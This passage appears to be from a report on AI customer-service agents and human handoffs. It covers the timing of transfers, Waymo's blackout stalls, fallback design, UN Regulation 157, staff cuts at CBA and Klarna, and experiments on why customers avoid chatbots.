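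Wang and colleagues did not test separate roles, but their figures allow a rough comparison. Of every 1,000 chats, the agent can start 58, and about five of those would end in a handoff after frustration. If specialists prevented the whole 0.928-point loss in each of those handoffs, they would save just under 5 rating points in total. If the change also removed the benefit to the other 942 chats, the firm would lose 86 points. Mixed roles are clearly better at Taobao's volumes.

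On the same assumptions, using specialists becomes the better option once the agent starts a little over half of all chats. That threshold is uncertain because the benefit to other chats would probably change with the agent's share of the work, and nobody knows how many losses a specialist could prevent.

Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, studied a meal-delivery company that introduced AI for its chat staff. Staff who worked only in chat reported better moods afterwards, while those who also worked in other channels reported worse ones. The researchers attribute the worse moods to a changed point of comparison. This is only weak evidence for specialisation, because dividing time between chat and other channels is different from dividing it between an AI agent's chats and one's own.

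### When a gatekeeper should let go

Call centres had to decide when to transfer a customer long before AI agents existed. In *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, Hathaway, Kagan and Dada (2021) examined the choice a front-line worker, or gatekeeper, faces between continuing to try to solve a problem and passing it to an expert.

Managers at one bank were worried about transfers. Some employees transferred 4% of callers who had trouble accessing online banking, a common problem, while others transferred 37%. In April 2018 the bank changed how it scored employees. ICMI's *Tackling Transferred Calls Through Your Agent Scorecard* explains the scheme, in which employees started each call with 80 points, could earn up to 20 more for finishing quickly, and lost 20 for a transfer. A fast transfer could therefore score the same as a slow solution. Over the next six months, the median transfer rate fell from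 13.6% to 8.9%.

That drop doesn't show whether the bank had too many transfers before or too few afterwards. Hathaway and colleagues built a model to work out the right number. In the version they tested, a first attempt takes τ₁ units of time and succeeds with probability p₁. If it fails, a second attempt takes τ₂ and always succeeds. A solved problem earns r points and a transfer costs c. When there is always another customer waiting, the gatekeeper's average earnings per unit of time are:

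Transfer after one failure: (p₁r − (1 − p₁)c) / τ₁

Keep trying: r / (τ₁ + (1 − p₁)τ₂)

Each formula divides the average points earned from a customer by the average time spent on that customer. In the experiment, r was 100, p₁ was 0.5 and τ₁ was 10. If a second attempt takes 30 units of time and there is no penalty for transfers, transferring earns 50/10 = 5 points per unit of time and continuing earns 100/25 = 4. The gatekeeper should transfer the customer, even though the second attempt is certain to work, because she could use the time to help somebody else.

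The researchers recruited 322 people online to play the gatekeeper for money and kept the 273 who had understood the task. The table lists the six main versions.

| Time for second attempt | Charge per transfer | Points per unit of time: transfer | Points per unit of time: continue | Better choice | How often people transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Transfer | 68% |
| 25 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | Transfer | 65% |
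| 15 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.7 | Continue | 36% |
| 30 | 10 | 4.5 | 4.0 | Transfer | 55% |
| 20 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Continue | 29% |
| 15 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.7 | Continue | 26% |

People tended to choose the better option but made many mistakes. They also overreacted to the charge. Transferring has the same 12.5% advantage in the second and fourth rows, yet people transferred 65% of the time without a charge and 55% with one. After adjusting for the payoffs across all versions, Hathaway and colleagues found that a charge reduced transfers by about 14 percentage points. The effect almost disappeared in an extra version where the advantage of transferring was larger and easier to see.

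A manager who penalises transfers may therefore get fewer of them than she intended, and more customers stuck with somebody who can't help them. Firms that reward staff for high containment run the same risk. The experiment doesn't show whether an AI agent trained or instructed to avoid handoffs would overreact too.

The best time to transfer also depends on the length of the queue. Suppose the second attempt takes 30 units of time, transfers are free, and there is a one in ten chance in each unit of time that another customer is waiting. Under the full model, always transferring earns 2.63 points per unit of time, always continuing earns 2.94, and transferring only when somebody is waiting earns 2.96. In a second experiment, people transferred more when others were waiting, with no consistent bias toward transferring or continuing.

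This reasoning changes when the gatekeeper is an AI agent. A worker should hand over a hard case because other customers need her time, but an agent can talk to thousands of customers at once, so continuing with one doesn't delay the others. A firm that applied the formula to its agent would find almost no reason for an early handoff. The formula leaves out the time the customer loses to extra attempts, so it would ignore the dishwasher customer's 12 minutes of photographs and vouchers.

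The later model by Dada and colleagues adds the experts' queue and a choice between warm and cold transfers. In a warm transfer, the first worker explains the case to the next before leaving. In a cold transfer, the customer arrives with no introduction. In the researchers' survey, customers preferred warm transfers even when they meant a longer wait. Chatbots usually make cold transfers, so even a well-timed handoff can annoy customers who have to start again.

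### Fewer offers of a person, about as many handoffs

Customer-service agents can also give up too soon, as some coding agents did during brief outages. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb tried to reduce this when it replaced its support assistant. In the old system, one model chose what to do and wrote the reply. It could write that a person would be able to help when it hadn't decided to involve one. In the new system, a large model must call an escalation tool to start a handoff, and the smaller model that writes the reply can't start one.

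Airbnb compared the old system with the new one in a randomised trial in early 2026. By 5 March, 1,328 users had the old system and 1,346 had the new one.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that offered a person | 9.56% | 2.49% |
| Replies that routed a user to a person at the user's request | 5.60% | 3.08% |
| Actual handoffs | 8.56% | 8.20% |

Offers to hand users over to a person fell by about three quarters, but handoffs barely changed, so most of the missing offers had evidently not been leading to a handoff. Anyone who judged the old assistant by its offers would have thought it gave up far too easily.

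Zhao and colleagues take the steady handoff rate as evidence that the new system wasn't keeping users who needed a person from reaching one. The steady rate is reassuring but not conclusive. If the rate is measured per user, a sample of this size is compatible with anything from a fall of about 2.5 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. The mix of users who reached a person could also have changed while the overall rate stayed the same. Airbnb has other safeguards, including separate programs that send safety-related cases straight to people, and users can ask for a person at any point.

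In a longer comparison, with about 139,000 sessions on each side, escalations fell by roughly 1.7 percentage points and the "self-solve" rate, which appears to count users who didn't need a person, rose by about 1.8. If those users' problems were solved, the old system was handing over some cases too early. But Airbnb also changed the instructions, the training and the software that ran the models, so the trial doesn't show how much of the difference came from the escalation tool.

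### Taking over after a failure

A person who takes over from a machine may also face a customer who doubts they are talking to a human. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied 138 customer-service employees and more than 250,000 chats at a company that gave its staff AI-written reply suggestions. According to *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study, staff replied 22% faster and showed more empathy with the suggestions. But when a chatbot had already failed customers, very fast replies made them suspect they were still talking to one, while slower replies improved their mood.

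The company gave employees the tool at different times, so the evidence about the tool is stronger than the evidence about reply speed. According to the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the data also come from December 2020 to November 2021, before today's chatbots. Still, the finding is a reason not to judge a handoff by how quickly the person answers. A clerk who mentions the order number and the photographs of the cracked door might reassure the customer more than one who replies within two seconds, though the study didn't test this.

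Staff used the AI's suggestions slightly less after a chatbot had failed to understand a customer. They may have trusted the AI less, or guessed that the customer would dislike anything that sounded automated, but the data can't show which.

Customers with a repeated complaint gained little from the tool, because its suggestions helped staff give them more information but no better solutions. In one case, a customer kept getting the wrong delivery because of a new fulfilment centre. The employee could explain this and offer credit, but the customer replied that it was "not a solution". Handing a case over at the right time can't help much if the person who receives it has no power to fix the cause.

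### Randomising the moment of handoff

To find out how much timing matters, a firm would have to randomize the moment of handoff. It could set its monitoring program to flag the first mild sign of trouble, earlier than Taobao's apparently did, then randomly assign each flagged chat to be handed off immediately or after two, four or six more replies from the agent. Because the random assignment would come after the flag, the groups would contain the same mix of patient and irritable customers.

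The analysis would have to keep every chat in its assigned group, including those the agent resolved before the handoff was due, because those successes are the benefit of waiting. Leaving them out would compare all the early cases with only the hardest late ones, a problem similar to the one in the Taobao comparison. Customers who asked for a person would get one immediately and stay in their assigned group. This would shrink the measured differences, but forcing them to wait for the experiment would be hard to defend.

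Such a trial needn't be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

chats, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. With a retrial rate of 43%, σ² is 0.43 × 0.57 = 0.245, so detecting a change of three percentage points takes about 4,270 chats in each group. Detecting a change of 0.4 in ratings takes about 310 rated chats, or 1,800 in total if 17% of customers leave a rating.

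The 302 supervisors in the Taobao experiment had 972 handoffs after frustration in 17 days. At that rate, they would have needed about five months to supply the 8,540 chats required for a two-way comparison of retrials. All 38,000 workers, at the same rate per person, could have supplied them in less than two days.

Randomising individual chats still wouldn't show how much longer the queue would get if every chat were handed over early. To measure that, the firm would have to assign whole shifts to early or late handoffs, in teams that don't share a queue, and record every customer's waiting time. It would need many more chats, because customers on the same shift tend to have similar experiences.

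## Safe fallback paths when no one is free to take the case

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In uncertain cases, a car could also send a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and it waited until somebody answered. That evening so many cars sent requests at once that some waited at junctions and added to the traffic jams.

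Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of these stops, and people had to fetch it in the rest. Some of the 1,593 stops were due to ordinary congestion, so the count overstates how often a car waited that long for an answer. But it leaves out shorter waits, and even a much shorter one can block a junction.

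The city held a hearing in March 2026. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo apologised. The surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews, so crews who needed cars moved had to wait too.

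Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its main remedy is to have the cars request fewer checks. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and a sudden rise in requests sets off an internal alert. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that a Waymo director told the hearing that cars informed of a regional outage don't need to contact anyone at a dark traffic light.

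Dropping the checks is probably more effective than hiring more remote staff, but the checks were there for safety. If the staff said yes almost every time, as Claude Code's users do with permission prompts, dropping them makes little difference to safety. Outsiders can't judge whether that's the case, because Waymo's filing gives no figure for how often staff told a car to wait.

Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). He argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the U.S. road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote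 staff.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests that sorting and assigning requests badly can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so it mattered which car got its answer first. He also points out that without wireless communications the cars would have had no remote help. Waymo's new message about a blackout would also fail to reach the cars if the network went down first.

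### Requests that share a cause

Queueing formulas usually assume that requests arrive independently, as when one customer's dishwasher cracks and another's parcel is lost. In a large firm, the ups and downs in such requests mostly cancel out, which is how 96 clerks could answer 1,100 requests an hour promptly while being busy 95% of the time. But efficient large teams have the least room for a fault that affects everybody at once. Those 96 clerks can handle at most 1,152 requests an hour, so a fault that adds 5% overloads them. The small shop's three clerks, who were idle more than two thirds of the time, could handle three times their usual load.

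AI agents make such faults more likely. If a new returns policy is confusing, a hundred copies of the same model may all get stuck on the same sentence as soon as the policy takes effect, while a hundred clerks would misread it in different ways and at different times.

Suppose five clerks can clear 60 requests an hour and normally receive 50. The average wait is just under four minutes. Then the payment tool breaks, and requests rise to 150 an hour. The queue now grows by 90 an hour, so after 40 minutes about 60 requests are waiting and a new one will wait an hour.

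If an engineer fixes the tool at that point, requests fall back to 50 an hour, and the clerks shorten the queue by only ten an hour. They need six hours to clear the backlog from a 40-minute fault.

A manager who plans by averages would not anticipate this. If the shop is open ten hours a day and the tool breaks once a month, the fault adds about 67 requests to the usual 15,000, which raises the monthly average from 50 requests an hour to 50.2.

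| Response to the fault | Waiting after 40 minutes | Wait for a new request | Time to clear the queue after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 min | 6 hours |
| 50% more staff, arriving after 40 minutes | 60 | 40 min | 1.5 hours |
| 50% more staff from the start | 40 | 27 min | 1 hour |
| After 10 minutes, one answer covers every case with the same cause | Back to normal | About 4 min | None |

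The table leaves out random variation, which matters little when the overload is this large. Extra staff help most with the recovery, even if they arrive late. The single answer works best because it removes two thirds of the requests already waiting and prevents the rest. To give it, an employee looks at the broken tool once and tells all the agents to hold their refunds until noon.

Waymo's blackout message works the same way and has the same weakness, because somebody has to judge correctly which cases share the cause. If ten of the held refunds have a different problem, those customers will wait until noon for nothing. Better timing by the agents, as in Wang, Liu and Wang's model of several agents sharing one person, can make good use of the clerks available but can't add more.

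### What to do with a case in the meantime

A fallback path should list the steps for the agent to try, in order. The options below start with those the agent can take alone and end with acting without an answer.

| Option | Safe when | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The fault may clear, and doing the step twice does no harm | The shop pays the refund twice |
| Continue with unaffected work | That work doesn't depend on the missing answer | The agent builds on a guess |
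| Undo | Nobody has acted on the change yet | The courier has already left |
| Hold in a safe state | Waiting costs little, and a named person will look at the case | Everyone forgets the case |
| Send to a second team | That team has the authority and isn't dealing with the same fault | Both teams are overloaded |
| Call back at a stated time | The customer can wait, and staff will be free by then | The firm breaks its promise |
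| Proceed on a default after a time limit | The firm can reverse the action at little cost | Silence passes for approval |

If an agent gets no reply from the payment tool, it can't tell whether the refund went through, and retrying could pay the customer twice. The usual protection is to give each refund its own number, so that the tool can recognise a repeat and reject it. Retries also put more load on a service that is already struggling. If 500 agents retry every ten seconds, they send it 3,000 calls a minute. Agents should wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, so that they don't all retry at once.

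While the payment tool is down, the agent can still check the order and find out when a courier is available. It shouldn't send the courier yet, because if a clerk later refuses the refund, the customer will have neither the dishwasher nor the money. If the agent has already booked the collection, it should cancel while cancelling is free. A half-finished change is often worse than no change, for example when a coding agent has renamed a function in one file but not in the eleven others that use it.

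A held payment is the standard example of a safe state. It lets the shop keep the $640, but it can harm the person waiting for the money. A customer may have to buy another dishwasher in the meantime, and a worker whose wages are held over a weekend may be unable to pay rent. A hold therefore needs an end date as well as an owner. It also needs a complete handoff report, because the person who reads it may come to the case days later.

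A second team would have to be large to solve the problem by itself. In the example, it would need to clear 90 requests an hour just to stop the queue growing, one and a half times what the original clerks can do. It also helps if the second team is somewhere else, because a power cut in San Francisco doesn't cut the power in Manila. At the San Francisco hearing, The Voice of San Francisco reports, a city supervisor asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines in an emergency. Distance does make it harder to understand what is happening on a particular street.

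Callbacks spread the work out, provided the firm offers times it can keep. After the repair, the clerks have ten spare slots an hour, so they can call the 60 waiting customers over the next six hours. If they promise everyone a call within the hour, they will have to break 50 of those promises or make 50 new customers wait. Calls that staff don't make by closing time should carry over to the next morning, which doesn't happen at Social Security.

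### When nobody answers a request for approval

An agent can use a default for small choices. If nobody says which of two collection slots to reserve, it can take the earlier one and change it later. But it shouldn't treat silence as approval for something that can't be undone, because a clerk who hasn't replied may be at lunch or may have gone to ask a colleague about the request.

Suppose the shop lets a large refund go through if no clerk objects within 30 minutes. On a normal day, only about one request in 240 waits that long, so the rule lets few refunds through unread and saves those customers a longer delay. When the payment system's fraud check breaks and requests rise to 150 an hour, the wait reaches 30 minutes within 20 minutes. From then on, the clerks get to only 60 of every 150 requests in time, so about 30 of the 50 that arrive in the next 20 minutes will go through unread.

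The approvals therefore fail in bulk, just when something is known to be wrong. A fraudster could cause the failure deliberately by submitting a hundred junk claims and waiting for his own to go through.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* records a person's approval as a signed decision. This is sensible for irreversible actions such as payments, because the payment tool can refuse to pay without a signature. If no one signs before the time limit, the agent should alert someone more senior and keep holding the payment.

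Automatic refusal can do harm. The customer with the cracked dishwasher would lose her refund because the clerks were busy, and she might not realise that nobody had looked at her claim. If waiting could also do harm, the agent should take the step that is easier to reverse. For example, if a customer reports a stolen card and no one is free, the bank's agent can freeze it. At worst she can't pay for lunch, whereas leaving the card open could cost her a month's salary.

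### When stopping is dangerous

An agent handling a chat or a payment can just stop. A car can't always stop safely, as seen at the junctions in San Francisco, and neither can an agent that is halfway through moving a clinic's appointments to a new calendar. In these cases, the fallback path has to leave things in a better state than when the agent got stuck.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) describes a complete fallback path for automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself at up to 130 km/h while a driver sits behind the wheel. The system may operate only on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. When it can't continue, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", stopping with as little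 danger as possible.

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered from 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a warning with a sound or vibration, turns off films and games on its screens, and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and adds vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre and turns on the hazard lights | 361 m |
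| About 19 s | Stands still | 524 m |

The distances assume that the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4.0 m/s², the most the system should normally aim for. If the need for the driver is foreseeable, for instance at a motorway exit, the system must therefore alert him early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if he does nothing. At 130 km/h, that means alerting him at least half a kilometre before the exit. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin immediately.

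The car also checks beforehand that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs, such as blinking and a head movement, in the past 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver and issues a takeover request within 15 seconds. Except after severe failures, it gives up control only to a driver who is holding the steering wheel. Few office workflows check as carefully that a person has accepted a case.

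Not every stop is safe, so under the regulation the car must choose the least risky place it can reach. That may be the hard shoulder, but a system that can't change lanes will stop the car in its current lane. For this reason, a system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre. Once stopped, the car keeps its hazard lights on and doesn't move off again without manual input.

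These figures come from the version in force since January 2023. Judging by the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), none of the four supplements up to June 2025 changed them.

The regulation did not apply to Waymo, because it assumes a driver in the car and the United States isn't one of the 57 parties in the United Nations treaty record, but the comparison is still useful. A car under Regulation 157 has a next step ready if its request goes unanswered, while Waymo's cars kept waiting for an answer. They could also have had a time limit, after which a car would cross as at any four-way stop if the way was clear, or otherwise pull over at the first opportunity.

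Smith has argued for four years that the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition" should set a minimum level of safety that a stop must meet. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't has not reached a minimal risk condition. That is stricter than Regulation 157, which accepts a stop in the lane as a last resort.

Regulation 157 also avoids the queue, because each car asks its own driver for help. If a thousand cars need help in a snowstorm, the requests go to a thousand drivers. Robotaxi companies save money by sharing a much smaller staff across their cars, so their fallback has to work when that staff has more requests than it can handle. SFCTA notes that Waymo would not tell the city how many remote operators it has per car.

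Regulators have since begun to set limits for fully driverless cars. California's rules require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). These limits protect emergency crews but don't cover a car that is waiting for its own company to reply. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

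### Removing the people behind the agent

All the options that involve a person assume that the firm still employs enough people. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its union that it would cut 90 jobs, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot that answered incoming calls. Weeks later it reversed those 45 cuts. The bank told Information Age that it had not considered everything relevant to the business, and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant". It apologised and let the employees stay.

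Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the bank had claimed the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phone. Both claims could be true if demand grew faster than the bot could absorb it.

Even if the claim was right, it doesn't seem to justify the cut. Forty-five people on a 38-hour week work 1,710 hours. Removing 2,000 calls would save that much time only if each call took up about 51 minutes of staff time, including breaks and paperwork. The bank may have expected the bot to improve, or had other reasons it didn't publish.

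Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a weaker example than its reputation suggests. CX Dive says it had gone "all in on AI" a year earlier, when it laid off workers and paused hiring. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He now wanted customers to know they could always reach a human.

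But Klarna had never got rid of its human support. It still outsourced the work to a few thousand people, and hoped to replace them eventually with staff who log in from home when they like. Fortune (2025) reported two new recruits. A tech writer who had tried the bot the year before complained that it recited documents, but found that it passed him to a person quickly.

Staff who can log in from home might be very useful in a surge because they don't have to travel, but they might be hard to find on a Saturday evening in December. A firm that counts on them would need to pay some of them to be on call. Siemiatkowski presented the plan as a way to improve quality, not as cover for emergencies.

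Neither company published figures on waiting times or on what happened during surges. We also hear much more about firms that change their minds about cutting staff than about firms that cut staff and managed well, so these two cases are poor evidence that such cuts usually fail. They do suggest that a firm can misjudge how much it depends on its staff even on ordinary days, when the mistake is easiest to notice. Spare capacity for bad days is even harder to justify because it looks wasteful most of the time.

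### Testing the fallback path

On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars were again part of a traffic jam in San Francisco, as more than 100,000 visitors came for the fireworks. The mayor wrote to the state that, according to reports, the manual overrides for emergency crews "did not work as designed". ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) also includes Waymo's reply that it has successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. The jam had a different cause from December's, so it isn't evidence that the blackout remedy failed, but it shows why a firm needs to test for more than the last emergency. The mayor asked for proof that the cars could handle large incidents.

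A useful load test would send the workflow three times its normal requests, with all the extra ones due to a single fault, because randomly chosen cases wouldn't test whether anyone notices a common cause. The firm should measure how long staff take to act and how long the oldest case has waited, since the average wait can stay low while fifty people are stuck. At Waymo, about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension of service. In the example with the five clerks, more than 80 requests would be waiting after that long.

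In another drill, staff ignore a set of test cases for two hours, and an auditor then checks where each one ended up. No payment should have gone out without a signature. Every held case should have an owner and a date, and every test customer should have received a message saying when to expect an answer. The firm should repeat the drill with the network disconnected, because an agent that can't reach people may also be unable to receive their instructions.

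A drill should include any people outside the firm whom the plan relies on. Firefighters should try the override on a real car in the street, and the second team should take real cases at a busy hour without advance notice. The drill should continue until the queue is back to normal, because some customers will have phoned as well as waited in the chat, and a clerk working through the backlog could pay them twice.

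One successful drill is limited evidence that a fallback path works, even if 300 held cases pass through it without a wrong payment. Those cases all went through the same fault on the same afternoon, so they are closer to one test than to 300. If they were independent, the firm could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. Twenty successful drills with twenty different faults would be much better evidence, though at the same confidence level the path could still fail in up to 14% of such faults. Simulations can easily cover hundreds of faults, but they can't show whether the person on call will answer the phone at 3 a.m.

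## Why customers avoid service agents

A customer who once waited an hour because a chat agent's payment tool was broken may phone next time without opening the chat. She might be prejudiced against machines, or she might be responding sensibly to a service that makes her try the agent first and sends her to the back of a queue if it fails. The firm needs to know which, because making the agent friendlier would not shorten the queue.

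Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, tried to separate these explanations. They first asked 400 people in the United States about a recent contact with either a chatbot or a human agent. At least three quarters of the chatbot users got through in under a minute, compared with a third or fewer of those who contacted a human agent. But the chatbots resolved 34% to 42% of requests, compared with 79% to 87% for human agents.

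In the second half of the survey, 54% of respondents said they preferred people because people can handle more complicated requests, and only 16% because they liked dealing with a human. Another 12% preferred chatbots because they did not like dealing with a human, so human contact was a reason to choose a chatbot almost as often as it was a reason to choose a person. The remaining 17% preferred chatbots for their speed.

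These answers suggest that customers avoid chatbots more because of the service than because of prejudice, though people may not know or admit why they prefer a person. Kagan and colleagues ran the survey in June 2022, before ChatGPT, and again in July 2023, so the resolution rates are a poor guide to today's agents. Most of the chatbot users (73% in the first wave, 61% in the second) said they had no choice of support options. When customers have no alternative, a firm can't learn what they prefer by counting how many use its chatbot.

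### A bot that saves two minutes on average

Suppose it takes 10 minutes in all to get a refund from a person. A bot takes 2 minutes and succeeds 40% of the time. If it fails, the customer still needs the full 10 minutes. The bot route then takes an average of

2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 minutes

A customer who cares only about her average time should try the bot. That route averages 8 minutes, but each attempt takes either 2 minutes or 12, and 12 is more likely.

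Her choice also depends on how likely she thinks the bot is to succeed. The bot saves time on average only if its chance of success is above 2/10, or 20%. If earlier chatbots have led her to expect 10%, she expects trying the bot first to take 11 minutes on average, so she phones instead. She may be wrong about this bot, but her estimate comes from experience rather than prejudice. If the bot took 12 minutes, as the agent in the dishwasher case did, no success rate would make it worth trying.

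Suppose the second stage takes 6 minutes instead of 10. The average falls to 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.6 minutes, and the worst case falls to 8. Even if the bot fails, the customer now finishes sooner than if she had gone straight to a person, so the risk of failure is no longer a reason to avoid the bot.

The shop could do this without letting anyone jump the queue. Say the customer spends 5 of the 10 minutes in the queue and 5 with a clerk. Holding her place while she tries the bot saves 2 minutes of queueing, and a clear handoff report saves the clerk 2 minutes of reading, which leaves 6 minutes.

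### Separating transfers, uncertainty and dislike of bots

Kagan and colleagues tested whether people choose the faster route when they know the odds. In their first experiment, 597 participants each made 33 choices between two services. One had a queue followed by a single stage that always solved the problem. The other started immediately, but its first stage could fail, and the participant then had to queue for a second stage. Three of each participant's choices, picked at random, then played out in real time before the participant could collect a fixed payment, so choosing the slower service meant a longer wait.

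In one of these choices, the queue and each stage lasted 20 seconds, so the one-stage service took 40 seconds. The two-stage service took 20 seconds, plus another 40 if the first stage failed. With a 50% chance of failure, it also averaged 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 seconds. The researchers varied the success rate or one of the times so that, in every 11 choices, the two-stage service was faster on average in five, slower in five and tied in one. Somebody who minimised average time and tossed a coin for the tie would choose it an average of 5.5 times out of 11. About half the participants faced the same choices with all times doubled.

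| Version | Two-stage service | Labels | What could put people off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Always has both stages, with the same average time | None | The transfer |
| Uncertain | May end after the first stage | None | The transfer and the uncertainty |
| Labelled | May end after the first stage | "Chatbot" and "live agent" | The transfer, the uncertainty and the bot |

In the fixed version, participants chose the two-stage service 4.47 times out of 11 with short waits and 4.32 times with long ones. (The paper reports these figures for the one-stage service, but its conclusions make sense only if they are for the two-stage service.) The transfer alone therefore reduced the share of two-stage choices by 9 to 11 percentage points, although it added no time on average.

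Uncertainty reduced it further, by 1.80 log-odds with short waits and 2.59 with long ones. For effects the paper also reports as percentages, one unit of log-odds corresponds to 5 to 7 percentage points, so this drop was very roughly 10 to 17 points.

Kagan and colleagues use the term "gatekeeper aversion" for people's reluctance to use a service whose first stage may fail and pass them to a second. This aversion appeared even when neither service had a label, so it can't be a prejudice against machines.

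With short waits, the better choice saved participants at most ten seconds on average, worth only about six cents at their rate of pay. But if they hadn't cared which service they used, they would have chosen the two-stage service about half the time, and they chose it much less often. They also avoided it more when the waits doubled.

### How much the word "chatbot" matters

Algorithm aversion means preferring a person to an algorithm even when the algorithm performs as well or better. Most research on it is about people using algorithms at work, so Kagan and colleagues ran two preliminary tests to see whether it applies to customers. In the first, 113 people tried a bot and a live agent for 20 seconds each, then chose one for another 40 seconds; 56 chose the live agent. In the second, 100 people chose between two-stage services that were identical except that one started with a bot and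 the other with a live agent; 49 chose the one that started with the live agent.

Neither test detected any aversion to the bot. But with 100 people, the true share who prefer a live agent could be from about 39% to 59%, so the tests could have missed a modest aversion.

In the main experiment, the labels made almost no difference when waits were short. When waits were long, they lowered the log-odds of choosing the bot by 1.12, or perhaps 6 or 7 percentage points in probability. Kagan and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion amplifies gatekeeper aversion when the stakes are higher.

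That is plausible, but it is their weakest result. The effect with long waits only just passed a one-sided test (p = 0.046), and the difference between the effects with long and short waits could easily be due to chance. The second preliminary test also gives some evidence against amplification. Both services in that test had two 40-second stages, as in the long version, yet people were no keener on the one that started with a live agent.

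A third experiment used the short waits and made the difference between bot and person more vivid. When research assistants played the live agent in a real chat, participants chose the bot 7.0 percentage points less often than with labels alone. When participants had to hold down a button during the live agent's service but press keys when the bot prompted them, they chose the bot 9.9 points less often.

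The first result is better evidence that people care whether they are dealing with a human, though they may have been attracted to the person rather than put off by the bot. The second is hard to interpret because holding down a button may be easier than watching for prompts. In a separate check without labels, 31% of people thought holding a button felt like dealing with a live agent, and 27% thought the same of pressing keys.

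Kagan and colleagues also estimated how much participants disliked each part of the process. Participants disliked a second with the bot about as much as a second with the live agent, and both about a quarter more than a second in the queue. After the bot failed, they disliked every further second 23% more than usual. This suggests that people mainly disliked the delay after a failure, rather than the time they spent with the bot.

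We can apply these weights to the refund example. The last column shows how many minutes on the direct route would be equally unpleasant.

| Route | Average (min) | Worst case (min) | Feels like (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a person | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bot, then 10 minutes if it fails | 8 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Same, with average times shown | 8 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Bot, then 6 minutes if it fails | 5.6 | 8 | 6.7 |

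In the second row, the bot's two-minute advantage shrinks to less than half a minute, so many customers would understandably go straight to a person. The weights come from waits of seconds, and reluctance grew when those waits doubled, so waits of several minutes may put people off more than the table shows.

### Getting more people to try the bot

The second experiment tested two inexpensive changes. One, showing people the average total time of both routes, had little effect when waits were short but raised the share choosing the bot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long. The choices were mathematically unchanged, so some people had evidently been misjudging or ignoring the average.

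A firm that uses this remedy should also give the worst case. In the refund example, "about 8 minutes on average" is true, but a customer with a train to catch in 11 minutes needs to know that it could take 12.

The other change was to whether a bot that failed told customers it had no solution or offered a wrong one. Telling them it had no solution raised the share choosing the bot by 5 to 10 percentage points in the choices where the bot saved time, but only when waits were short. Kagan and colleagues also recommend telling customers in advance which requests suit a chatbot. That seems sensible, but they didn't test it.

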